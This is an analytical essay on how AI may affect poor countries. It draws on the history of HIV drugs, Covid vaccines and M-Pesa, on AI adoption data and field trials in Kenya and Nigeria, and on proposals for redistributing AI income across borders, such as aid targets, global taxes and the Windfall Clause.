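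Workers can still do well when their share of income falls, provided the economy grows enough to make up for it. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, assumes that without AI the economy would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of income. If AI raises growth to 5%, the economy after ten years is 34% larger than it would have been, and workers need only a 45% share to earn as much as they would have without AI. At 10% growth, they need 28%. If the labour share instead falls to 22.9% at 10% growth, making up the workers' loss would take 5.3% of GDP.

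In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45.2%. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60), while capital owners' income is 81% higher. Workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs lose 31% of their combined pay, and other workers gain nearly the same amount in total.

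This balance depends on how easily firms can get more capital. When Korinek and colleagues assumed that capital was harder to get, GDP rose by only 21.3% and the labour share fell to 41.2%. Workers' total income was then about 17% lower than without AI. Poor countries, where credit is scarce, may be closer to this case.

Tabarrok's argument also assumes that the people who gain live in the same country as the people who lose. The table applies the extreme scenario's percentages to an imaginary poor country with a GDP of 100 and shows what happens if foreigners own all the additional machines.

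| | Without AI | With AI, residents own the machines | With AI, foreigners own the new machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132 | 132 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Residents' income from capital | 40 | 73 | 40 |
| Total income of residents | 100 | 132 | 100 |

GDP rises by a third in the last column, but residents earn no more than before. They may still gain from cheaper goods, and their government can tax the foreign owners. A 30% tax on the extra 33 would raise about 10, or 7% of GDP, which is a lot for a state that collects 15% of GDP in taxes. But a foreign company can reduce its taxable profit by charging its local branch high fees for software, and many poor countries would struggle to detect this. If the company builds a robot factory in Ohio and closes its factory in Dhaka, Bangladesh can no longer tax the factory's profits. Korinek and Stiglitz argue in their INET article that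 when a whole country is worse off, no domestic policy can compensate the losers.

Tabarrok's remedies are also designed for rich countries. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he suggests cutting taxes on wages and raising taxes on consumption, which capital owners pay too. At a labour share of 45%, each dollar shifted this way saves workers 55 cents. Governments in poor countries collect little tax on wages, so they have little to shift.

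### Growth that has to be shared on purpose

Tadepalli argues that past development needed little redistribution because industries such as textiles paid most of their new income to workers. China's record fits this argument, since poverty there fell quickly in the 1980s and early 1990s even though tax revenue was falling as a share of the economy. If growth comes from machines instead of workers, governments will have to tax the machines' owners before most people benefit. Tadepalli expects the United States to do this but is less sure about developing countries. That doubt is reasonable because their tax systems are weak and their transfer programmes are small.

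A few automated factories would be much easier to tax than an informal economy. Deciding to share the revenue would then be a bigger problem than collecting it, as with Congo's mining royalties.

Some people fear that AI will also weaken governments' motive to share, a problem they call the "intelligence curse" by analogy with the resource curse. Tadepalli illustrates it with a 15th-century autocrat who could not treat peasants too badly because he needed them to farm his fields. If the farms ran themselves, he might jail the peasants. In a milder version, governments spend less on schools and clinics once growth no longer depends on educated and healthy workers. Korinek and Stiglitz offer some historical support, arguing that the Industrial Revolution's need for a productive workforce encouraged public schooling.

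Tadepalli does not expect the curse to take hold in rich countries, because their democratic norms are well established. He worries that governments in the poorest countries might let their citizens sink into poverty. Latham-Proença's model suggests that those countries have the most time to prepare, since low wages make automation unprofitable there until machines become very cheap. But a ruler needs revenue more than he needs a productive population, so if a foreign-owned mine or factory run by robots pays for his army, he can neglect everyone else long before local farms automate.

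Governments also spend on people for reasons other than their work. South Africa pays its child grant although about a third of its labour force is unemployed, and Brazil's Bolsa Família has outlasted changes of government. Voters in both countries can punish a government that stops paying, so the risk of losing support is greater where elections are absent or rigged. People can also be treated badly when their work is needed, as Congo's cobalt miners are.

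## How earlier technologies and AI have reached poor countries

Latham-Proença based his ten-year delay mainly on the history of earlier technologies, and his model assumes that poor countries eventually use AI as fully as rich ones. That history supports the short delay much better than the assumption of full use. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries, from cotton spindles to the internet. They found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than before, but that poor countries have fallen further behind in how much they use them.

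### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri separate a technology's adoption lag from its intensity of use. The adoption lag is the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The intensity of use is how much of the technology the country ends up using for its level of income. If telephones spread in Ghana along the same curve as in Britain but 40 years later, Ghana's adoption lag is 40 years longer than Britain's. If Ghana's curve also levels off at half the height of Britain's, its intensity of use is half Britain's.

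A country with few telephones on a given date may have adopted them late or may use them less. Its network's growth can show which, because a new technology usually spreads fast at first and then slows down. If the growth of Ghana's telephone network is still slowing sharply, the country probably adopted telephones recently. If growth has settled to a steady pace and telephones are still scarce, Ghana adopted them long ago and uses them less.

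The records covered 1,841 pairs of a country and a technology, and about two-thirds of these gave plausible and precise estimates. The average lag was 130 years for spindles, 47 for electricity, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. Lags shrank faster outside the West (defined as 17 rich countries, including Japan) than within it.

The gap in intensity of use, however, widened. By their fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology dating from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries, and one dating from 1980 only about 25% as intensively. The trend explains only about a tenth of the variation, so it gives a poor forecast for any one technology.

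The income gap between the two groups grew from 1.9 to 1 in 1820 to 7.2 to 1 in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put only these differences in technology into a growth model, it produced about three-quarters of that increase. Adoption lags accounted for most of the effect in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use accounted for most of it in the twentieth. They don't try to explain why intensity diverged. Bad roads or unreliable courts could hold back both incomes and technology, in which case more telephones alone would not have closed the gap.

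### HIV drugs

Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs in 1996, and deaths from AIDS there soon fell. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year. Most people with HIV lived in Africa, and almost none of them could get treatment.

In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian drug maker, offered a three-drug HIV treatment to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. Cipla could make the drugs because Indian law then allowed patents on the process for making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. Patents still blocked cheap imports elsewhere. When South Africa passed a law to make such imports easier, 39 drug companies sued the government. They dropped the case in April 2001 only after an international outcry. That November, World Trade Organization members affirmed that governments may license copies of patented medicines to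 protect public health.

Someone who lives on a dollar a day cannot spend 96 cents of it on pills, so cheap HIV drugs were of little use without donors. Governments and foundations set up the Global Fund in 2002, and in 2003 the United States launched an HIV programme, PEPFAR, and promised it $15 billion over five years. About 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking the drugs at the end of 2003. UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, counted 31.6 million people on treatment worldwide at the end of 2024, or 77% of people with HIV. The standard daily pill now costs less than $45 a year, or about 12 cents a day.

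Patients must take the pills for life, so health ministries also needed clinics, tests and a steady supply. Many trained nurses to do work that doctors had done. Governments also had to be willing to start treatment. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government held back treatment for years. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

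The arrangement depends on donors continuing to pay. When the United States froze foreign aid in January 2025, clinics in several African countries lost staff or closed. South Africa kept supplying the drugs because by then it was buying most of them with its own money.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Ghana received its first Covid-19 vaccines in February 2021, less than three months after Britain gave its first dose outside a trial. But by the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters of people in high-income countries.

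By January 2021, rich countries with about 16% of the world's people had bought more than half of the Covid-19 vaccine doses on order. COVAX, the international scheme meant to supply everyone else, planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. It relied heavily on a single Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports in the spring of 2021 when its own epidemic surged.

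Price was a smaller obstacle for COVID-19 vaccines than it had been for HIV drugs. AstraZeneca's vaccine cost a few dollars a dose, and donors were willing to pay. But buyers with less bargaining power paid more. South Africa agreed to pay $5.25 a dose for the same vaccine that cost the European Union about $2.16.

India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization in October 2020 to suspend patents on Covid products. Its members agreed to a much narrower version in June 2022, when doses were no longer in short supply. An earlier waiver would probably have helped less than Cipla's freedom to copy HIV pills did. A competent chemist can work out how to make a pill, but vaccine makers needed specialised equipment, scarce ingredients and know-how that was not in the patents. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, but no rival sold a copy of its vaccine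 that year or the next.

Getting Covid-19 vaccines to people was also difficult. In 2021 the Democratic Republic of Congo gave up 1.3 million of its first 1.7 million doses because it could not use them before they expired, and Malawi burned almost 20,000 expired doses. Doses often arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates, which made campaigns hard to plan. By the time supplies were plentiful, many people no longer saw the disease as a threat, and vaccination coverage in low-income countries levelled off at around a third.

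Covid vaccines reached low-income countries late. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that these countries would have had 45% fewer Covid deaths in the first year of vaccination if each had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people.

### Mobile money in Kenya

In March 2007 the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by text message. For example, a cleaner in Nairobi can hand cash to a shopkeeper who works as an agent and credits her phone. She can then send the money to her mother in a village, who collects cash from an agent there. Early on, sending and withdrawing 1,000 shillings (about $14) cost about 55 shillings. The usual alternatives were to take the cash in person or pay a bus driver to carry it.

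By late 2009 about 70% of Kenyan households had someone who used M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile money service, and by 2014 about 96% did. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared households in areas that gained many M-Pesa agents with those in areas that gained few. They estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty. Safaricom did not place agents at random, so they may have gone to areas that would have done well anyway, which could explain part of the difference.

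M-Pesa spread without a large donor programme because users benefited from their first transfer and paid fees that covered the cost of expansion. Britain's aid agency had helped pay for the pilot. Customers needed only a basic phone, which millions of Kenyans already had. Safaricom had to recruit and supply the agents, and it had more than 100,000 of them within a decade.

Demand and regulation mattered as much as the technology. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom run M-Pesa without a banking licence. Nigeria's central bank kept phone companies from offering mobile money for years, and its use grew slowly there. In South Africa, where most adults had bank accounts, M-Pesa attracted few customers and closed in 2016.

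| | HIV drugs | Covid-19 vaccines | M-Pesa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Over $10,000 a year in 2000, $350 in 2001, under $45 now | About $2 to $20 a dose | About 5.5% to send and withdraw 1,000 shillings |
| Patents and know-how | Indian firms could copy the pills | Few firms could make the vaccines | No obstacle |
| Who paid | Mostly donors, later some governments | Donors, after rich countries had placed their orders | Users |
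| Delivery | Clinics, tests and lifelong supply | Cold storage and mass campaigns | Shopkeepers |
| Local demand | Strong among patients, but some leaders resisted | Faded before supply arrived | Strong from the start |
| Coverage | 77% of people with HIV worldwide in 2024 | Under 10% in low-income countries at the end of 2021 | 96% of households in 2014 |

In all three cases, the technology was available cheaply before it was widely used, but a low price was enough by itself to spread it only where users could afford it and benefited immediately. HIV patients could not afford even the lowest price, so their treatment has always depended on funding from others.

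AI has one big advantage over vaccines in that rich buyers cannot use up the supply of a model that anyone may download and copy. But running a model takes chips and data centres, which rich buyers can still buy up, and the most capable models need the most of both.

### Who uses AI

Poor users can try a chatbot without a donor's help. The World Bank notes that the cost of using advanced language models has fallen considerably and that developers can download others, such as Qwen and Llama, for free. These downloadable models play a role somewhat like that of generic drugs. But their share of notable new models has declined steadily since 2020, so the World Bank warns that these favourable conditions may not last.

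Use still follows income closely. The World Bank gives these shares of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025:

| Country group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High-income | Nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet at all, so the last figure means about one person in 500.

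Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22.9% in the first half of 2025. In the Global South the share rose from 13.1% to 15.4%. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio barely changed. The North's rate was 1.75 times the South's in early 2025 and 1.79 times in early 2026.

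The Global South includes large middle-income countries, so its average doesn't show how widely AI is used in the poorest ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates from similar data that AI adoption is over 50% in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore but under 10% in many lower-income economies.

These estimates are weakest for poor countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft starts with the share of its own users who use AI, then scales it up using estimates of how many people in a country have a desktop computer and how much more people there use phones. Where few people own a computer, the result depends mostly on the scaling. It could easily miss a Nigerian trader who asks a chatbot questions on a borrowed phone.

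AI companies' own records show a similar divide. Anthropic scores each country by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use. High-income countries average 2.02, about four times the middle-income figure, according to the trade portal eTrade for all. India scores about 0.27 and Nigeria about 0.2.

AI use within poor countries is also very uneven. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, uses five waves of Anthropic's data on Claude, from January 2025 to February 2026, to measure how concentrated the value of AI use is in a few occupations. Its index is close to 1 in developing economies, so nearly all the value comes from a small group of professionals. In high-income economies it averages 0.4 to 0.5 and is falling in many countries. Programmers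 use Claude heavily, so data from a cheaper or more general chatbot might show a broader spread.

Fan and Nguyen also estimate that the time AI now saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. They value each hour by what it costs to employ the worker, so an hour saved for a nurse in Malawi adds very little to the total, however much it helps patients.

Students may be a more promising group than professionals. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that schooling was the most common use in every income group, and that its share was larger in poorer countries. Leisure use rises with income. That pattern might change as AI spreads beyond early adopters, who are probably better educated than their neighbours.

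Language explains part of the gap, and that part has improved fastest. Countries whose languages are common in AI training data have adopted generative AI at about twice the rate of other countries. Fan and Nguyen find that use broadens more slowly where English is not an official language. In South Korea, the share of people using AI grew by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. The share also grew by 25% or more in Laos and Cambodia. Developers now test models in Swahili and Yoruba, but most African languages have far less text for training models.

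Better translation won't help people who are offline. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, namely electricity, an internet connection and a device. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page adds that many people with internet on their phones hardly use it, partly because of the cost of data.

### The World Bank and the UNDP

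The World Bank is encouraged by how fast AI has spread. Steam engines reached lower-income countries about 80 years after high-income ones. The lag was 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. By contrast, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

This comparison overstates how well AI has reached poorer countries. The older figures measure how long lower-income countries took to adopt a technology widely, while the ChatGPT figure measures early visits from middle-income countries. Those countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so half of the traffic is less than their share of the population. Comin and Mestieri would expect this combination of a very short adoption lag and low intensity of use.

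The Bank also estimates that AI could make workers more productive in over 16% of jobs in developing economies, compared with over 18% in advanced ones, according to *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026). Jobs at risk of automation are much rarer in poorer countries. So the Bank sees a chance for these countries to gain nearly as much as rich ones while losing fewer jobs.

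The UN Development Programme (UNDP) emphasises the opposite danger, that countries with good power supplies, computing and skills will take most of the gains from AI, so that incomes which have been converging for decades begin to diverge again. Its December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific is titled *The Next Great Divergence*, after the period when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. The UNDP estimates that AI could add about two percentage points a year to the region's growth, but this estimate does not cover Sub-Saharan Africa, where most extremely poor people live.

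The two organisations differ more in tone than in evidence. The World Bank itself expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if AI use and the mix of jobs stay as they are. In rural Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Across the region, almost 90% of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. More than 80 countries had published an AI strategy by mid-2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so.

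Firms look better placed than households. The World Bank surveyed businesses in countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that adoption had risen sharply to match the US rate. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, and it found wider gaps among smaller firms and for more complex uses. Most extremely poor people work on farms or in informal businesses, which such a survey leaves out.

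### Field trials

Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya access, through WhatsApp, to an AI business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The others received a standard business training guide. Over about five months, the adviser had no detectable effect on average sales and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained roughly 15% to 20%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost roughly 8% to 10%.

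A result like that is bad for poverty reduction because the weaker businesses did worse, and an average hides it. The researchers suggest that struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. Good advice about which fabric to stock is easy to follow, but a plan to rescue a failing shop may need money the owner doesn't have. The trial needs repeating because splitting a sample into groups makes chance findings more likely and newer models give better advice.

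Teaching has produced better results. In Benin City, Nigeria, World Bank researchers ran a six-week after-school programme in 2024 in which secondary-school students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, guided by a teacher. The researchers assigned places by lottery. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. But the comparison group got no after-school lessons, so the gain combines the effects of AI, the teacher and extra hours of study. The schools also had computers and internet access, which most rural schools in the region lack.

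In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health tested an AI assistant that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The trial covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without it. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Those clinicians' patients were no more likely to report feeling better, but most patients recover from common complaints anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and the gains appeared only after Penda coached its staff to act on the warnings.

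The Penda trial shows that AI can improve care in an African city, at clinics that already keep electronic records. Good trials in other settings are scarce. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

AI tools can also fail when they are trained on data from elsewhere. In Nigeria, an AI system trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A skin-disease app's developers reported about 70% accuracy, but when researchers tested it on patients in Uganda, its top five diagnoses included the right one only 17% of the time.

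Some uses of AI need very little from the recipient. A weather forecast, for example, can reach a basic phone and requires no records about the farmer. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecast led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. The value of a forecast still depends on whether the farmer can borrow money for seed when good rains are predicted.

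### Scarce inputs and scarce experts

Economist Daniel Björkegren explains in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* why AI may raise output less in poor countries than in rich ones. Fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income countries. Companies in rich countries mostly add AI to jobs that skilled knowledge workers already do. If AI made each of these workers 30% more productive and all workers earned the same, output would rise by 12% in rich countries and by 3% in poor ones.

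Those few workers also have less data for AI to work with. Data centres can be in another country, but a model can't analyse clinic records kept on paper or market prices that nobody writes down. Björkegren doubts that even millions of data scientists would do much for small farms, because a lack of analysis isn't what holds those farms back. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, reaches a similar conclusion for low- and lower-middle-income countries, where the knowledge-intensive services that gain most from AI are small.

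The World Bank replies that a shortage of experts is a reason to expect larger gains from AI. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37. An AI system that reads X-rays may save an American hospital some money, but in a district with no radiologist it provides a service that did not exist before. Björkegren partly agrees, suggesting that fully automated knowledge work could help less educated workers, because a shopkeeper could ask for a complete marketing plan without needing a specialist to supervise the AI.

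AI could help clinics in poor countries more than those in rich ones because poor countries' clinics misdiagnose more patients, but drug shortages limit the gain. Suppose a patient recovers only if the clinic makes the right diagnosis and has the right drug in stock. A clinic in a poor country diagnoses 50% of its patients correctly and has the drug for 40% of them, so 20 patients in 100 recover. If AI raises correct diagnoses to 90%, 36 recover, a gain of 16. A clinic in a rich country that always has the drug and goes from 85% to 90% correct diagnoses gains only 5. The poor clinic gains more if it has the drug for more than one patient in eight.

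A lack of complementary inputs reduces what poor countries gain from AI, but they may still gain as much as rich countries or more. The gain depends on whether missing expertise is the main obstacle to a task. Expertise is often the main obstacle in reading X-rays for tuberculosis, since the treatment is cheap. In cancer care, other obstacles often matter more, because an early diagnosis does little for a patient who cannot get chemotherapy.

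In the IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) stress people's ability to learn and adapt new tools. They advise countries below a certain level of human capital (education and skills) to seek AI that makes learning easier, not just wider access. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had access to an assistant that could chat in plain English, and the weaker ones still did worse.

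The World Bank promotes "small AI", low-cost tools that can get around some of these limits by working through voice calls and text messages on basic phones, as M-Pesa did. These tools are better suited to farm advice and reminders to take medicine than to the long, multi-step work that the strongest models now do. Those models need more computing power, and Björkegren expects that poor countries will have to work with the leading AI companies to get versions that understand local languages and conditions.

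Poor countries may also face less resistance to AI. Björkegren notes that their residents worry less about losing jobs to it, and that these countries have fewer professional rules protecting human experts. New York, by contrast, has considered a law to stop chatbots from giving advice that licensed professionals normally provide. A country with two doctors per 10,000 people has good reason to be more permissive, but a patient harmed by a medical chatbot there may have no regulator to complain to and no realistic way to sue.

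## Proposals for sharing AI income across borders

People living on less than $3.00 a day could not buy much of what AI produces, so economists, philosophers and AI companies have suggested ways of sending them part of the income from AI. Similarly, HIV drugs reached most poor patients only after governments and donors agreed to pay for them. Foreign aid shows how much rich countries have been willing to send so far.

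### What rich countries give

In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that its 34 main donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their national income. The 2024 share was 0.34%, according to Kanaga Raja, writing for the Third World Network. Only Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%) met the target in 2025. The United States gave 0.09%, the lowest share of these donors, according to DW. Global Bar Magazine's *OECD-DAC* (2026) quotes a forecast that Sweden will drop below 0.7% in 2028, for the first time since 1974.

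After adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the total decline. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, to the lowest level since 2014. Donor countries' direct aid to Sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% in 2025, and the OECD expects it to fall by another 11.6% in 2026, which would reduce it by about a third in two years.

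Much of the remaining aid does not go to the poorest countries. Donors counted as aid $23 billion they spent on refugees within their own borders. Donors and EU institutions gave $44.9 billion to Ukraine, compared with $29.2 billion to all of Sub-Saharan Africa. According to *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026), donors are also delivering the remaining aid less effectively.

Very little aid reaches poor people as cash. The CALP Network, which tracks cash programmes, estimated that cash and vouchers made up about a fifth of humanitarian aid in 2022. If that share held in 2025, cash and vouchers would have totalled about $3 billion, or less than 2% of all aid. The true total is somewhat higher, because donors also help some governments pay regular cash benefits.

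Ending extreme poverty at the $2.15 line would cost an estimated $304 billion a year, or 1.7 times all the aid that donor countries gave in 2025. If every donor met the UN aid target, aid would rise by $295 billion to about $469 billion. The increase would cover almost the whole cost, provided donors spent all of it on payments to the poor. The existing target is therefore about large enough, and donors could meet it without AI wealth.

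AI companies spend on a similar scale. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The $304 billion is about 41% of the four companies' combined total. The world can therefore raise sums of this size, but the companies expect to earn their money back with a profit, and donors don't get cash transfers back, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone has $304 billion to give away.

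### Whether richer donors give more

If AI makes rich countries richer, they might give more without any new scheme. The OECD compares changes in aid with economic growth:

| Year | Change in aid | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +4.0% | −4.1% |
| 2021 | +8.1% | +6.3% |
| 2022 | +16.8% | +3.3% |
| 2023 | +1.0% | +1.8% |
| 2024 | −6.1% | +1.8% |
| 2025 | −23.1% | +1.7% |

Donors do not seem to become more generous as their economies grow. Aid rose during the pandemic while donors' economies shrank, rose fastest in the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and fell sharply in a year of ordinary growth. This record covers only six years, but the pattern looks similar over a longer period. Donors gave about 0.5% of their national income in the early 1960s and have never returned to that share, although their people are now several times richer.

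Economic growth has raised aid in dollars but has not led donors to give a larger share of their income. If AI made donors' economies a third larger and they still gave 0.26% of their income, aid would rise by about $58 billion a year, less than a fifth of the cost of ending extreme poverty. Donors would have to give a larger share to cover the rest.

Major donors are also prioritizing military spending while the gap between aid and need widens, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026). EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026) reports that world military spending reached a record $2.9 trillion. Among newer donors, the United Arab Emirates raised its aid by 55.5% in 2025 and Qatar by 23.4%, but the twelve donors outside the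 OECD's main group that report their figures gave only $13.3 billion in total.

### Taxes on AI profits and capital

If full automation sends almost all income to the owners of machines, taxing wages will raise little revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) therefore favours either taxing capital to fund a universal basic income or creating "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a share of the capital itself.

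They also consider a country that trails in technology, where foreigners own a fraction *ζ* of the machines. If the machines earn *rK* a year and the government taxes those earnings at a rate *τ*, its residents receive

(1 − *τ*)(1 − *ζ*)*rK* + *T*,

where *T* is what the government pays out. Suppose machines in the country earn $100 million, foreigners own 80% of them and the tax is 20%. Local owners keep $16 million, the government can hand out $20 million and $64 million leaves the country. For residents, Growiec and colleagues note, it makes no difference whether foreigners or an autonomous AI collect that $64 million.

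A worldwide tax would avoid that leak, but no authority can levy one. Governments came closest in 2021, when more than 130 agreed in talks led by the OECD to let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profits wherever their customers live. The OECD later estimated that this would raise $17 billion to $32 billion a year. The treaty could not take effect without the United States, where many of the companies are based, and the Trump administration rejected the deal in January 2025.

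Taxing the owners would raise more. In a 2024 report for the G20, the economist Gabriel Zucman estimated that a minimum tax of 2% on billionaires' wealth would bring in $200 billion to $250 billion a year. The tax would reach founders whose fortunes are in AI shares, but the money would go to the countries where the billionaires live, and their parliaments would still have to vote to send it abroad.

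Many policies for an AI economy assume a capable tax office. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 labour, welfare and tax measures and favours a negative income tax, in which the tax office pays people whose income falls below a threshold. This requires knowing people's incomes, and tax offices in most poor countries know very few of them.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if they ever earn more than any company has before. Signing should cost little, because a company pays only if it earns that much. A company might sign to win public goodwill or to recruit staff who care where the money goes.

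Suppose a company signs a clause committing it to give away 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any between 1% and 10%. World output is about $109 trillion. A company with profits of $200 billion a year would owe $0.9 billion, and one with profits of $2 trillion would owe about $192 billion. A single company would need profits of about $2.6 trillion a year for its payments to cover the full cost of ending extreme poverty. The clause would therefore insure against extreme concentration of wealth, but it would bring poor people almost nothing before that happened.

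A signed clause would be a contract, so a court could enforce it. But a company could move its profits into a subsidiary that never signed. By the time the company owed hundreds of billions, it might also be powerful enough to get the law changed. No major AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

OpenAI once made a similar commitment. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and everything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 the company replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks. At a 4% return the whole stake would yield about $5 billion a year, but none of the money is reserved for poor countries. OpenAI and its investors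 renegotiated the limit once large profits looked likely, and companies that sign the Windfall Clause might do the same.

Other proposals have followed the one from 2020. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a "Windfall Trust" that would hold part of the returns from AI for all living people. An organisation of that name now develops and publishes ideas for sharing AI's gains. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund to build AI skills and computing capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion, about 1% of what it would cost to end extreme poverty for one year.

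### Pledges by founders

Larger sums may come from people who have grown rich on AI shares. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) expects the AI boom to produce $50 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropy over the next few years. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe puts the range at $37 billion to $100 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, promising to donate more than half of his wealth.

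The Giving Pledge is a moral promise with no legal force. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, found in 2025 that only about a third of the American signers who had died had given away half their fortunes. Signers' shares can also lose value before they are sold.

Only about 6% of charitable giving in the United States goes to international causes. If AI donors follow that pattern, $3 billion to $6 billion of the $50 billion to $100 billion would go abroad. AI donors may well be more interested in global poverty than most, but even if the poorest countries received half of the higher estimate, it would cover about a sixth of the $304 billion.

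Wallace-Wells (2026), in *What Will Happen When the A.I. Barons Give Back?*, lists other ideas that AI billionaires have floated, including a basic income paid in compute (time on the computers that run AI). A family without electricity could use it only by selling it.

### Shares or machines

A government could also buy AI shares and pay its citizens the returns. South Korea's presidential policy chief suggested an "AI dividend" from the country's AI and chip industries. The National (2026) treats this idea as a question of ownership more than redistribution. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth. Both proposals cover only the country's own citizens.

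Poor countries don't have the money to set up similar funds. Cutting Malawi's extreme poverty to 1% would cost $4.3 billion a year. A fund earning 4% would need to hold about $108 billion to pay that, roughly eight times Malawi's annual GDP.

In an October 2026 post, Latham-Proença says he thinks poor countries should buy productive machines. He rejects the common advice to buy shares in leading AI companies, leave everything to markets, or send workers abroad for the money they send home. In his growth model, machines are the main source of income, so he wants poor countries to own as many as they can. He says each government should find out what stops its firms from buying machines, such as costly credit or unreliable power, and remove the obstacle. The firms' investment would then raise incomes, which would pay for more investment.

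Tadepalli calls importing automated machines the most optimistic strategy he has seen, because shipping a machine takes far less time than training a worker. His examples are self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots. But he points out that a country has to pay for them, either by borrowing abroad or by raising money from its own citizens. East Asian governments raised money at home by making people save at very low interest and lending the savings cheaply to businesses, but families who cannot afford enough food have little to save. High debt limits borrowing abroad, and the Center for Global Development suggests that indebted governments concentrate on improving governance and creating conditions in which firms can adopt AI.

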